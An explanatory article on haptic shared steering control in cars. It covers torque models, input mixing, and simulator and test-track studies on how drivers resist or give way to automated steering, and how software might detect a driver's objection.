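# How drivers can disagree with vehicle automation through steering force

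## What is shared control of steering, and what can driver and machine disagree about?

In shared control of steering, a driver and an automated system steer a car at the same time, in most designs by turning the same steering wheel. Suppose a car with such a system is on a country road where traffic keeps to the right, and a cyclist is riding near the right edge of the lane. The driver has moved a little to the left to leave room. The system is designed to keep the car in the middle of the lane, so an electric motor in the steering begins to turn the wheel back to the right, bringing the car closer to the cyclist than the driver likes. The driver feels the wheel move and holds it against the motor.

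For a second or two, the driver and the automation apply torque (turning force) to the steering wheel in opposite directions, and the sum of the torques determines where the car goes. The driver has objected without speaking, pressing a button or switching anything off. Researchers call such an exchange haptic, meaning that people feel it through touch and force. The automation disagrees only in the sense that its software has calculated a different steering angle from the one the driver is aiming for.

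### How software turns the wheel

The hardware is electric power steering, which carmakers fit to make the wheel easier to turn. Becker, Brewer and colleagues describe how it works in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. A sensor measures the driver's torque, a motor on the steering column or at the rack adds more, and a mechanical linkage carries the combined force to the road wheels. The motor can also turn when the driver applies no torque. Software can command it to compensate for a crosswind or, in a lane-centring system, to steer the car along the middle of its lane. Because the linkage never disconnects, the driver can feel the motor's torque in the wheel and push against it.

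Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical linkage between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Sensors read the driver's torque and angle, one motor turns the road wheels, and a second motor creates the steering feel. The driver therefore feels opposition only if engineers have designed the system to provide it. In their hazard analysis, Becker and colleagues list a hazard for steer-by-wire that they do not list for ordinary power steering: feedback at the wheel so misleading that it causes the driver to steer wrongly.

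### Trading, sharing and mixing control

Engineers have divided steering between driver and software in different ways, and the division determines what a driver can do if they dislike the result. Sheridan and Verplank drew an early distinction in 1978, writing about undersea robots. According to *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018), they defined control as shared when human and computer are active at the same time, and as traded when the two are active at different times.

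According to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020), most commercial autopilots trade control, so the driver and the system take turns steering. To move the car half a metre, the driver beside the cyclist would have to switch the system off, steer alone, and then switch it back on. Griffiths and Gillespie objected to this kind of exchange in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005), because an operator who takes over immediately loses the automation's precision and speed. They wanted a way to redirect the automation without first disabling it. Marcano and colleagues add that drivers tend to trust the automation too much, and then fail to regain control when a takeover request (a signal to resume driving) comes at short notice.

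If a machine can recognise every situation that needs a human and give notice early enough, the driver can safely attend to something else in the meantime. Abbink and colleagues (2018) accept that traded control may then be preferable. But they worry that what a machine can handle changes with the situation, sometimes quickly, which makes it hard to know when to hand over.

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) uses a definition of the term that has two conditions: the human and the automation can both exert force on the control, and the control's position remains the direct input to the vehicle. A lane-keeping system that pulls the wheel gently towards the middle of the lane is an example. Because of the second condition, the car follows the angle of the steering wheel however hard either of them pushes, so a driver who holds the wheel still prevents the automation from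 steering any further. Designers can set the strength of the automation's pull, called the level of haptic authority, anywhere from zero, which leaves manual driving, to a force that no driver can resist, which amounts to full automation.

Input mixing combines the two commands after the wheel. In a steer-by-wire car, software can take the angle that the driver asks for and the angle that the automation has calculated, and send the road wheels a blend. Marcano and colleagues write the blend as

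u = λ·u_a + (1 − λ)·u_d

where u_a is the automation's command, u_d is the driver's, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the automation's share. Say the driver asks for 4 degrees to the left, the automation's command is 2 degrees to the right, and λ is one half. The road wheels then turn 1 degree to the left, although the driver asked for four. At λ = 1 the driver's steering has no effect at all. Hence the difference that the review draws over final authority: a driver who pushes hard enough has it in a mechanically coupled car, while steer-by-wire allows designs in which the automation has it.

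Abbink and colleagues argued in 2011 that mixing hides disagreement. They discuss an aircraft control stick that works this way. The aircraft follows the autopilot while the pilot keeps the stick centred, and the pilot adds commands by moving the stick away from the centre. The pilot's hand feels the autopilot's actions as disturbances to resist. Because the pilot cannot easily tell what the autopilot is contributing, it is hard to know when or how to disagree with it. Mixing also changes how the vehicle responds over time, which probably disrupts the pilot's sense of how it handles.

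The 2018 definition can still include some input mixing. It covers any human and machine acting together, continuously, on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. This excludes warnings, because they don't steer, and stability control when it does what no driver could do unaided. Abbink and colleagues also require that each party directly perceive how the other is altering its intended action, without waiting for the vehicle's movement to reveal it. A blend that a driver can detect only by watching the road therefore does not qualify, unless a motor supplies the missing feel.

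### The horse and the rider

A comparison with horse riding has shaped much of the research on haptic shared control. In a 2003 NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being late for an appointment and cycling through a crowded, wooded park with a map. The cyclist keeps having to stop because it is very hard to read a map and dodge trees at the same time. A policeman on a horse doesn't have this problem, because the horse avoids the trees by itself and he knows through the reins and saddle what it is doing, even while looking elsewhere.

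A rider can keep a horse on a loose rein and let it choose its own way, or keep it on a tight rein and command it directly. The report leaves open whether a vehicle should have two such modes or a continuous range between them. The names can be confusing when applied to steering, because the automation holds firmly to its target steering angle on a loose rein and gives way easily on a tight one.

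The comparison's clearest treatment of disagreement is a row on the negotiation of "different wills" in a table at the end of the report. A conventional car involves no such negotiation, because only the driver has a will. In a conventionally automated aircraft, the negotiation is brittle and either/or, and the automation's side is largely implicit. With a horse, it is transparent and fluid. Flemisch and colleagues therefore want a vehicle to depart from its user's wishes only for good cause, and then with "transparency of will", meaning that the user should be able to sense how serious the situation is and what the vehicle is about to do.

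They acknowledge that horses make mistakes, that riding takes substantial training, and that engineers in 2003 were not close to building anything as capable as a horse. They also rule out copying the horse's temperament. This matters because a horse ranks its rider, and it may take the lead from an uncertain rider exactly when the danger is high.

Marcano and colleagues also compare shared control to a parent steadying a child's bicycle. The driver is the child, and the machine is the parent, who steps in when the child wobbles. A designer who starts from this comparison has already partly assumed that the machine is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

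### Path, manoeuvre and transfer

The driver who holds the wheel beside the cyclist could be disagreeing with the car about any of three things, and the driver's hands may do much the same thing in each case. The driver may want the car to run a little further left, which is a disagreement about the path. If a van is coming the other way, the driver may think the car should stay behind the cyclist, which is a disagreement about the manoeuvre itself. Or the driver may have lost confidence in the system and want it to stop steering, which is a disagreement about the transfer of control.

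The split between path and manoeuvre follows a standard division of the driving task into three levels, which Marcano and colleagues take from Michon. The operational level is the moment-to-moment control of the car, the tactical level is the choice of manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the strategic level is route planning, where shared control is rare. Designers can encourage cooperation more at one level than another, and *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compares two designs that differ in this way. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver delegates whole manoeuvres through a special interface. In H-Mode, named after the horse, the driver and automation also cooperate through touch to control the car.

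Disagreements about the path are matters of degree and can arise even when the driver and the automation both want to stay in the lane. Abbink and colleagues built a lane-keeping system that cut curves as human drivers do, and drivers still sometimes fought it, a sign that its line through the curve differed slightly from theirs. Compromise usually works in these cases because a car halfway between two acceptable lines is usually on a third acceptable line. It does not work the same way for disagreements about manoeuvres. Abbink and colleagues also point out that lane keeping and lane changing are opposite goals that nobody can meet at the same time. And if the driver wants to pass an obstacle on the left while the automation is steering to pass it on the right, a path halfway between the two leads into the obstacle.

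A dispute over transfer is about who steers, whatever the course. The automation may issue a takeover request when the driver is not ready, or begin to steer when the driver does not want it to. How much a refusal matters depends on who counts as the driver at that moment. The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It is an engineering body's recommended practice and not a law, though the US road safety regulator adopted its levels in a 2016 policy. The six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The level depends on which feature is engaged at the time, so one car can move between levels during a trip.

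At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the human remains the driver. SAE International calls these "Driver Support Systems". A driver who stops watching the road is neglecting the role but still holds it. Lane keeping assistance that intervenes only momentarily falls outside the levels, and it also leaves the human as the driver. So in the scene with the cyclist, if the car has ordinary lane support, the human is the driver even while the motor is turning the wheel.

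From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. According to Becker and colleagues, a Level 2 driver must resume control immediately on request, whereas a Level 3 driver gets an appropriate transition time during which the car keeps driving. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a state of minimum risk even if the driver is not ready to take over or never responds.

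### Four guidelines and the first evidence

Why let driver and automation hold the same wheel at all, if they may end up fighting over it? The case that Abbink and colleagues made in 2011 starts from four guidelines, which they drew from decades of research on automation, much of it in aviation. The human operator should:

1. stay in control at all times, while authority moves gradually between human and machine, whichever of them starts the change;
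2. get constant information on what the automation can do and where its limits lie;
3. interact with the automation continuously;
4. gain better performance, a lower workload, or both.

A torque on the wheel satisfies the second and third almost by definition, because the driver can feel at every moment that the wheel is not where the automation has calculated it should be. The first holds only if engineers keep the torque low enough for a driver to overcome. Experiments are needed to determine whether the fourth holds.

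Their best-known evidence on the fourth comes from Griffiths and Gillespie, who put eleven volunteers in front of a screen with a motorised steering wheel. The volunteers steered with the right hand and had to follow the centreline of a winding road in a simulated car moving at 15 mph. In half the trials, a virtual spring pulled the wheel towards the angle that would bring the car back to the line. The spring was light, with a stiffness of 1.2 newton metres per radian and a maximum torque of 0.82 newton metres, well below the limits of human strength. The researchers pictured it as a co-pilot with one hand on the wheel, whom the driver could overrule with slightly more effort.

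With the spring on, drivers' average deviation from the line fell by 30%. In a second experiment, the screen stayed blank unless the driver pressed a key for a one-second glimpse. With the spring, drivers needed 29% less viewing time and their deviation fell by 41%. In a third experiment, drivers also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had sounded a tone. With the spring, their deviation fell by 38% and they answered 18 milliseconds sooner.

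The experimenters deliberately placed obstacles on the centreline that the automation could not detect, so drivers had to steer against the spring to avoid them. Drivers hit 2.8% of the obstacles with the spring on and 0.57% without it. In the experiment with the blanked screen, they hit 6.4% with it and 1.8% without it. Both differences were statistically significant, although the first represents only about nine or ten collisions with the spring and two without it, across all eleven drivers. In the tone experiment, the rise from 3.4% to 4.3% was not statistically significant.

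Griffiths and Gillespie rightly call this a natural consequence of an assistant that cannot detect obstacles in its path. But the obstacles are the most informative part of the experiment for studying disagreement. The 30% improvement comes only from the stretches between obstacles, because the analysis left out the seconds around each one. It therefore measures how much the spring helped while driver and automation were aiming for the same line. When they were aiming for different lines, the drivers did worse with help than without it, even though any of them could easily have overcome the force against them.

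The simulation's makers acknowledged that it was far removed from actual driving, and the experiment was too short to show how people behave after a year with such a wheel. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged similar limits across the literature of the time. Researchers had compared haptic shared control with manual driving but seldom with automation, had usually assumed that the automation was perfect, and had paid little attention to trust, overreliance or the loss of skill over long use. Abbink and colleagues expected drivers to catch an automation error more easily when they could feel the automation's actions through the wheel than when they had only an alert, but said that nobody had yet proved this. Seven years later, Abbink and colleagues still found no solid evidence that shared control avoids the known problems of traded control. They partly blamed a "rather self-confirming" way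 of testing, which they admitted they had often used themselves.

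## How does a force on the wheel carry disagreement?

Drivers' ability to catch an automation error through the steering wheel depends on what they can infer from the torque they feel. Researchers often use a simple mechanical model in which the driver's arms and the motor each act like a spring and damper, pulling the wheel towards a preferred angle. If the two angles differ, the springs pull against each other and the driver feels the difference as a force.

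### Two springs on one wheel

In *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020) want a machine to share a task as two people do when they move furniture together. In their model, the driver has an intended wheel angle, θ_H. The stiffness of the driver's arms, K_H, is the torque they apply for every radian (about 57 degrees) between that angle and the actual one. The arms' damping adds a torque during movement, which slows sudden changes. Stiffness and damping together make up the driver's impedance, Z_H. Software makes the motor behave the same way, with a target angle θ_A and an impedance Z_A. The road adds its own torque, τ_V, through the tyres and the steering linkage.

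The angle of the wheel follows from all of these:

θ = (Z_H·θ_H + Z_A·θ_A + τ_V) / (J·s² + B·s + Z_H + Z_A)

J is the combined inertia of the wheel, the driver's hands and the motor, and B is the wheel's own damping. The symbol s stands for rate of change over time, so any term containing it matters only during movement. (The paper prints J without the s², which must be a slip, because inertia would then act like an extra spring on a stationary wheel.)

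For a wheel at rest, and without the road's torque, the equation shrinks to

θ = (K_H·θ_H + K_A·θ_A) / (K_H + K_A)

The wheel settles at an average of the two preferred angles, and the stiffer party pulls that average towards its own.

In an example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the driver wants the wheel 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the left, and the automation's target is 0.2 radians to the right. Both have a stiffness of 5 newton metres per radian. The two targets average to zero, so the wheel stays straight, and the driver holds 5 × 0.2 = 1 newton metre against an equal pull from the motor. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is about 5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of half a kilogram.

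Now suppose the driver tenses both arms and raises their stiffness to 15. The wheel moves to +0.1 radians, and the driver has to hold 1.5 newton metres to keep it there. If the driver's stiffness instead stays at 5 and the automation's falls to 1.25, the wheel moves slightly further, to +0.12 radians, and the driver has to hold only 0.4 newton metres, about a quarter as much.

The wheel does not reach the driver's target of +0.2 in either case, because a spring pulls only while it is away from its resting position. A real driver who noticed the car falling short would aim further left. Holding the wheel at exactly +0.2 takes 2 newton metres against the stiffer motor and 0.5 against the softer one.

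A simulation by Izadi and colleagues produced the same deadlock. When the simulated driver and the automation had opposite goals and the motor's stiffness was fixed, their commands cancelled out and the wheel hardly moved from zero. Software that lowers the motor's stiffness during a conflict can break the deadlock. But the simulation involved no human drivers, and it assumed the software was given the driver's intended angle and stiffness, which a real car would have to estimate.

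The road changes the result a little. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave their simulated car a road torque that pulled the wheel back towards the centre with 1.98 newton metres per radian. Adding it to the example moves the stiffened driver's wheel from +0.1 to about +0.09. The driver feels the road and the motor as one combined torque, and can't tell from that torque alone how much came from each.

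### Ignoring, resisting and giving way

In the example, the driver gained more influence over the steering by tensing up. People can also make their arms less stiff. Abbink and colleagues described three responses to a guiding force. A driver can ignore it by staying relaxed, resist it, or actively give way to it.

To resist, a driver tenses muscles that pull in opposite directions, which makes the arm stiff. Reflexes triggered by muscle stretch add more stiffness with less energy. Another reflex helps the driver give way. It relies on Golgi tendon organs, sensors that respond to the force in a muscle, and can let an arm yield to a push even more readily than a limp arm would.

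The difference between resisting the wheel and giving way to it is very large. For *Neuromuscular Analysis as a Guideline in designing Shared Control* (2010), Abbink and Mulder asked ten students to hold a motorised wheel while it pushed their hands about unpredictably. Depending on the trial, the students had to resist by keeping the wheel at a marked position, give way by keeping the force on it at zero, or leave their hands on it. For slow pushes, the same torque moved their arms about a thousand times as far when they gave way as when they resisted. The students could resist and give way better with two hands than with one.

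The factor of a thousand probably overstates what reflexes and muscle tension can do alone. The students had a screen that showed how well they were holding the position or the force, and Abbink and Mulder could not rule out that vision contributed to the slowest responses, below about one cycle per second. The factor also describes only the arms, and when students gave way, the wheel's own centring spring limited how far it turned. Still, K_H in the model clearly isn't a fixed property of a person. The same motor torque may move one driver into the next lane but hardly turn the wheel for another driver, or for the same driver a second later.

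These responses can be quick because part of each begins without a decision. A muscle that is already tense resists a push immediately, and a reflex follows before the driver has time to think. A driver who gets a warning light or tone instead has to notice it, work out what it means and choose a movement. In his lecture slides *Shared Control*, Abbink (2014) puts the delay in visual feedback at more than 200 milliseconds.

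In a simulator study that Abbink and colleagues summarise, drivers swerving around an obstacle responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner when the wheel made it easier to steer away than with no guidance. Abbink and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers were responding with their muscles and reflexes. That inference is reasonable, but the comparison was with unassisted driving, so the study doesn't show how much time a force saves over a warning tone. A response that fast also can't involve much judgement. A driver may stiffen against a good manoeuvre because it was sudden, which makes it harder to infer intent from torque.

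### How strong should the pull be?

The level of haptic authority, K_A in the model, is the torque the motor applies for each radian between the wheel's angle and the automation's target. Abbink and colleagues distinguish it from Sheridan's "level of automation", which can describe how much of a power plant is automated. The level of haptic authority describes only how forcefully a machine acts on one control that a person is holding.

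The torque a driver needs to hold the wheel 0.2 radians away from the automation's target varies widely between published designs. With the light spring that Griffiths and Gillespie used, it would be about 0.24 newton metres. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a soft setting of 5.96 newton metres per radian and a stiff one of 18.46, which would require about 1.2 and 3.7 newton metres.

Griffiths and Gillespie had already described the trade-off. A spring that is too stiff is hard for the driver to overpower, and one that is too weak does little to keep the car on its path. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured both effects. In their simulator, a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle suddenly stopped in the lane about one second ahead, and the motor steered left to avoid it. Drivers hit 29 of 128 obstacles with the soft setting and 6 with the stiff one. The soft setting probably did worse because startled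 drivers held on to the wheel and interfered with a correct manoeuvre.

Some drivers then experienced a fault in which the motor steered them towards oncoming traffic for no reason. Seven of the eight with the stiff setting crashed, compared with three of the eight with the soft one. The groups were tiny, although the difference was statistically significant. Drivers with the stiff setting reported that they had recognised the fault, which they could have felt or seen, but found it hard to override the motor in time.

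How strong guidance feels depends on more than stiffness. Abbink and Mulder adjusted both the torque that the motor applied when the car was heading off its planned path and the extra stiffness that held the wheel near the automation's preferred angle. They tested three combinations during lane changes, with only three drivers. With stronger guidance, drivers who relaxed or gave way followed the planned path more closely, and it was harder for drivers who resisted to continue straight. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, also treat the stiffness around the wheel's neutral point as a design choice.

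Designers mostly decide how strong to make the guiding force by trial and error, according to Abbink and colleagues, who found no user study of fixed-strength guidance that explained how its designers had chosen their forces. Abbink and Mulder suggest starting from measurements of the arm. Designers could tune the motor so that the wheel reaches the automation's target when the driver's arms are relaxed. Or they could use smaller forces, so that the wheel reaches the target only if the driver actively gives way, which should keep the driver more involved.

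I think this choice matters more for disagreement than its technical description suggests.

If the motor can move relaxed arms all the way to its target, a driver who does nothing has in effect agreed to the manoeuvre. With smaller forces, a passive driver's arms keep the car from completing the manoeuvre, and it makes the full turn only if the driver goes along with the motor. Abbink and Mulder also want an upper limit on the wheel's stiffness, based on how hard people can resist, so that a driver can always overpower the motor.

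### What a torque leaves out

At any moment, the torque on a wheel has a direction and a strength, but it doesn't convey the reason for the force. If the driver beside the cyclist feels a pull to the right, the software might not have detected the cyclist, in which case the driver should resist. It might also have detected both the cyclist and a car coming up fast on the left, in which case the driver should probably slow down. The pull can be identical in both cases. Similarly, the software can't infer from the driver's push that there is a cyclist.

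Even the strength of the pull is ambiguous, because it is the product of the motor's stiffness and the wheel's angle from the motor's target. A pull of 1 newton metre could come from a motor with a stiffness of 5 newton metres per radian whose target is 0.2 radians away, or from one with a stiffness of 20 whose target is 0.05 radians away. The driver could find out which by turning the wheel another 0.05 radians from the target, though few drivers will do this in an emergency. The pull would grow by a quarter with the first motor and double with the second.

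Some of the torque may assist the driver without signalling disagreement with their steering. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* analyses a design in which part of the guidance helps the driver through upcoming curves, whether or not the car is off course, and finds that this part contributes much of the joint performance of driver and automation. A driver who feels the wheel start to turn before a bend could easily mistake this help for a correction.

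The absence of force is also hard to interpret. In designs that Abbink and colleagues trace back to "virtual fixtures" in robotics, the control pushes back only as the operator nears a boundary, so no force means that the car is within its limits. In a design that guides the car along a preferred path, no force means that the car is on that path. In either design, it can also mean that the system has switched off or failed.

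A push of the same size on the wheel can have very different effects in two cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares haptic shared control, where the driver's torque adds to the automation's, with a form of traded control in which any driver torque above 0.2 newton metres reduces the automation's authority to zero.

### When the force no longer matches the steering

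This explanation assumes that the torque the driver feels comes from the same opposing torques that steer the car. Input mixing breaks that link. Its formula looks almost the same as the static equation above, with the automation's share written as λ instead of K_A/(K_H + K_A). In a mechanically coupled car, the driver can reduce that share by tensing both arms, and feels the automation's opposition while doing so. With input mixing, the software sets the share, and the driver may feel no opposition.

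Abbink and Mulder give the example of a steer-by-wire lane-keeping system that adds nothing to the driver's steering while the driver stays in the lane. If the driver steers out of the lane, the system adds its own steering to turn the road wheels back. The driver cannot overrule the system and, without force feedback, may not know that it is active.

In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) say that the same arrangement gives drivers less work and spares them the discomfort of struggling against a motor. To test what happens when the driver and the automation disagree, they simulated a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle that the automation had not detected. The simulated driver tried to steer around it while the automation kept steering for its original path.

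The larger the automation's share, the worse the car avoided the obstacle and the more the driver had to steer, even though the simulated driver gave staying on the chosen path a thousand times more weight than in ordinary driving. When the driver and the automation were following the same path, a larger share for the automation improved tracking and reduced the driver's work. Stiff guidance has the same trade-off, but here the driver has no opposing force to push against.

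The driver has to turn the wheel further to overrule the automation when the automation's share is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding the obstacle takes a steering command of 0.3 radians to the left, and the automation is commanding 0.1 radians to the right. Alone, the driver would turn the wheel 17 degrees. The driver has to turn it 27 degrees if the automation's share is 0.3, and 71 degrees if it is 0.7.

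Li and colleagues also compared a simulated driver who has learned how the software blends the two commands with one who steers as if driving alone. The driver who steered as if alone did not steer further to compensate for the automation, and avoided the obstacle even less well. They consider the driver who has learned the blend a better model of a person, mainly because it fits the intuition that drivers compensate for a pull they know about. No human drivers took part, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn the blend, or how they would learn it from a wheel that doesn't push back.

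To fix this, they had the software detect disagreement and change the shares. It compared the driver's steering with the steering expected from a driver following the software's path, averaged over the last second. When the gap passed 0.1 radians, the driver's share rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Detection took one second, during which the car travelled 20 metres. The switch then caused a sudden drop in the driver's steering, because the same wheel angle now had more than twice the effect.

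Steer-by-wire can still give drivers feedback through the wheel, but engineers have to decide what the driver should feel. Böhle and Schick (2025), in *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators*, write that tuning steering feel still often depends on experts' repeated subjective judgements in real vehicles, and that the growing market focus on steer-by-wire challenges this way of working. A wheel that experts judge pleasant to steer may not let a driver feel a disagreement with the automation.

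Drivers can also feel a force that misleads them. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave a third group of drivers a wheel with much the same torque as the soft setting. These drivers could feel the motor and turn the wheel against it, but the software ignored their steering. They hit none of the 128 obstacles while the automation worked. When it steered towards oncoming traffic, all eight drivers who faced that fault crashed. With the soft setting, five out of eight drivers had avoided a crash.

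A mechanical link between the driver's torque and the steering doesn't guarantee that the driver can influence the steering either. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching advanced driving skills, the driver's torque and the motor's torque add up to determine the steering. But at the highest level of assistance, the motor also applies a counter-torque meant to cancel the driver's, so that ideally the wheel turns as if nobody were holding it, however hard the driver pushes. This may be a sensible way for a learner to begin on a racing track, since the assistance can later be reduced until the driver has full control.

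Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues (2014), in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance*, tested a steer-by-wire car on a test track. During an emergency swerve, the car disconnected the driver from the steering for a limited time, but recognised an override if the driver countersteered beyond a threshold. Among 45 participants, disconnecting the driver improved obstacle avoidance compared with a coupled wheel. Even with the override, however, drivers were less able to counteract a swerve that the car should not have made.

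## How can the machine tell disagreement from a reflex or a resting hand?

Software has to recognise a driver's objection before it can respond, and often it has little more to go on than the torque the driver's hands apply to the wheel. Suppose a sensor reads 1 newton metre to the left while the motor is pulling to the right. Like the motor's pull, this torque depends on both stiffness and aim. It could come from a relaxed driver (5 newton metres per radian) aiming 0.2 radians to the left of the wheel's actual angle, or from a tense one (20 newton metres per radian) aiming only 0.05 radians to the left. The relaxed driver may be trying to leave the lane, while the tense one may just want a slightly different path within it.

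A driver may also turn the wheel without meaning to. Half a kilogram of weight from a tired arm resting on the left side of the wheel can produce about as much torque as a deliberate steering input. The same hand resting at the top produces almost none, so software could mistake a change of posture for disagreement.

Hands also resist any sudden movement of the wheel simply because they have mass. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, separate the torque at the point where the hands touch the wheel, τ_c, from the torque that the driver's muscles produce, τ_msl:

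τ_c = τ_msl − I·α − b·ω

Here I and b are the inertia and damping of the driver's arm, and α and ω are the wheel's angular acceleration and speed. When a pothole or the motor jerks the wheel, the last two terms oppose the movement even if the muscles do nothing. For example, if the inertia is 0.1 kilogram square metres and the acceleration is 10 radians per second squared, the arm's inertia alone produces 1 newton metre against the movement.

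A sensor between the wheel and its shaft measures τ_c. Any intention the driver has contributes to τ_msl, which Nishimura and colleagues consider difficult to measure and did not calculate. Even τ_msl would not distinguish intention from reflex, because muscles contract in both cases.

### The first push

When a motor steers unexpectedly, most drivers push back, and the start of that push is probably involuntary. Benderius (2014), in *Modelling driver steering and neuromuscular behaviour*, tested seven adults and nine twelve-year-olds in a driving simulator. While a reading task distracted them, the motor turned the wheel for one second, first with 1 newton metre and on a later occasion with 3. Electrodes on both forearms recorded activity in muscles that tighten the grip.

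Benderius shows the responses of one child and one adult in detail. In both, a stretch reflex began about 50 milliseconds after the motor started. He calls the next response, at about 200 milliseconds, a cognitive action, although he considers it automatic and subconscious. The child then kept both forearms tense, at about a fifth of their maximum, until the motor stopped. Recordings of two people are weak evidence for how drivers in general react, but physiologists do expect a delay of 50 milliseconds for this reflex.

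Software could easily misread two movements in these recordings. The adult's reflex seems to have been strong enough to turn the wheel briefly against the motor, as if the driver had chosen to steer the other way. When the motor stopped, the wheel lurched in the direction the driver had been pushing, until another reflex and a slower correction stopped it.

In earlier experiments, Benderius had tried to help distracted drivers out of danger. The first put 40 drivers in a simulator on a collision course with an oncoming car, and for half of them the motor steered away from it. Those drivers typically steered against the motor. He and his colleagues then tried gentler steering when the car was about to leave the road, with 56 drivers on a test track and 41 in a simulator. Most drivers still resisted, though some had also been warned just beforehand.

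Many drivers in this position do not know that the car has steered. Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, put 40 drivers in a simulator and exposed them to a collision they could not avoid. Most gripped the wheel hard or steered against the system, and most said afterwards that they had not been aware of the intervention. Drivers who had not noticed it can hardly have been objecting to it. On a second drive, the experimenters told the drivers to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly more of them did. So people can suppress the reaction to some extent, at least when they have just been through the same emergency.

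Telling when a reflex ends and a decision begins is harder. In *Localizing Changes in Driver Behavior via Frequency-pattern-analysis*, Schneider, Sieber and Färber used a real car that steered 60 drivers to the left, once because an obstacle had appeared and once on an empty road. They expected drivers to resist at first in both cases, as they would hold the wheel against a gust of wind, and then to give way if they saw an obstacle. But the great majority kept resisting even when there was an obstacle.

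Schneider and colleagues then searched the torque recordings for moments when the frequency of the signal changed. In both conditions, they found one at about 360 milliseconds that no change in the motor's torque explained. They suggest that drivers may have begun to resist deliberately at that point. This is only suggestive evidence of a boundary between reflex and deliberate resistance, because the strength of the push did not change then and the method runs a significance test at every moment in the recording.

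They write that in a very similar experiment with a smaller swerve, drivers' opposition began to fall at about 500 milliseconds. That would fit a decision at 360 milliseconds, plus 140 milliseconds for the muscles to carry it out. It also suggests a different reason why the 60 drivers kept resisting. The larger swerve may have taken the car further left than they thought necessary, so some of them may have accepted the manoeuvre's purpose but disagreed with its path. A push can therefore begin as a reflex and continue as disagreement without a gap between them.

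Some designers provoke such reactions on purpose. *ReflektAS*, by Kullack, Ehrenpfordt and colleagues, describes a system that tries to keep a car on the road by triggering the driver's own steering reflex, because reflexes are quick and reliable. A sudden movement of the driver's hands in such a car would be what the designers intended.

### Thresholds and waiting times

The simplest way to detect an objection is to set a torque limit and treat anything above it as an objection. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* uses a limit of 0.2 newton metres, which is about the torque from a 100-gram weight hanging from the side of the wheel. A resting arm can easily exceed that. With a higher limit, the machine ignores the arm but also misses a relaxed driver who pushes gently but wants a large change of course.

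Ordinary steering also exceeds a low torque limit. When drivers in Nishimura and colleagues' simulator changed lanes without assistance, their torque peaked at an average of 1.4 newton metres in one scenario and 1.8 in the other. If the software measures only the size of the torque, it will also count steering in the same direction as the motor as disagreement.

Designers can require a push to last a minimum time before it counts. This filters out jolts from potholes and the first reflex, but not a resting arm, which can press on the wheel for minutes, or a reflex that turns into a sustained grip. Purucker, Neukum and Schneider (2015), in *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, found that drivers in simulated city traffic damped the automatic steering between 200 and 600 milliseconds after it began. If software waited for that phase to pass, a car at 100 km/h would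 travel about 17 metres before the software responded to the driver.

Hesse, Schieben and colleagues tested both a waiting time and a threshold in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, and found drawbacks to each. They tested the waiting time first, apparently in the test-track experiment that Heesen and colleagues reported. For the first half second of an emergency swerve, the car ignored the driver's steering. For the next 0.3 seconds, the driver could regain control by steering against the swerve, and after that the driver regained control in any case.

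When the swerve was needed, 14 of 15 drivers avoided the obstacle. When the car swerved for no reason, all 15 went more than 0.85 metres off course, the experimenters' limit for a swerve under control. The average was 1.82 metres, at only 30 km/h. The waiting time had filtered out both the drivers' unhelpful reactions to the needed swerve and their justified objections to the needless one.

The recordings seemed to offer a better criterion, since drivers had turned the wheel less than 22 degrees against the justified swerves and more than 22 degrees against the false ones. In their next study, Hesse and colleagues therefore returned control as soon as a driver steered more than 22 degrees against the swerve. They tested this in a simulator at 100 km/h, with 42 drivers who experienced the automatic steering and 15 who did not.

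All 42 drivers crossed the threshold when the swerve was false, so in one sense the software detected every objection. But they took about 0.7 seconds on average to cross it, and by then the car had gone too far for any of them to stay within 0.85 metres. When the swerve was justified, 37 of the 42 avoided the obstacle. Some drivers apparently crossed the threshold then too, but Hesse and colleagues report that they still followed the evasive path.

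A threshold of 10 degrees would have given control back sooner in the false swerves, but it would also have let more startled drivers interrupt the justified ones. No threshold avoids both errors as long as startled and objecting drivers can make the same movement. Their movements may also overlap more than the first experiment suggested, since its justified swerves took place at 50 km/h and its false ones at 30 km/h, on different parts of the track.

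The right setting depends on how serious a mistake would be. In ordinary lane keeping, a driver who has to push for half a second before the system gives way is only slightly annoyed. In an emergency swerve at 100 km/h, detecting the driver's objection after 0.7 seconds is hardly better than never detecting it. Hesse and colleagues doubt whether drivers can control a false swerve at all in such situations.

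### Comparing the two torques

Software can also use the motor's torque, which it knows because it commanded it, and the movement of the car. Nishimura and colleagues multiply each party's torque by the car's sideways speed and average the result over a short period that ends at the present moment:

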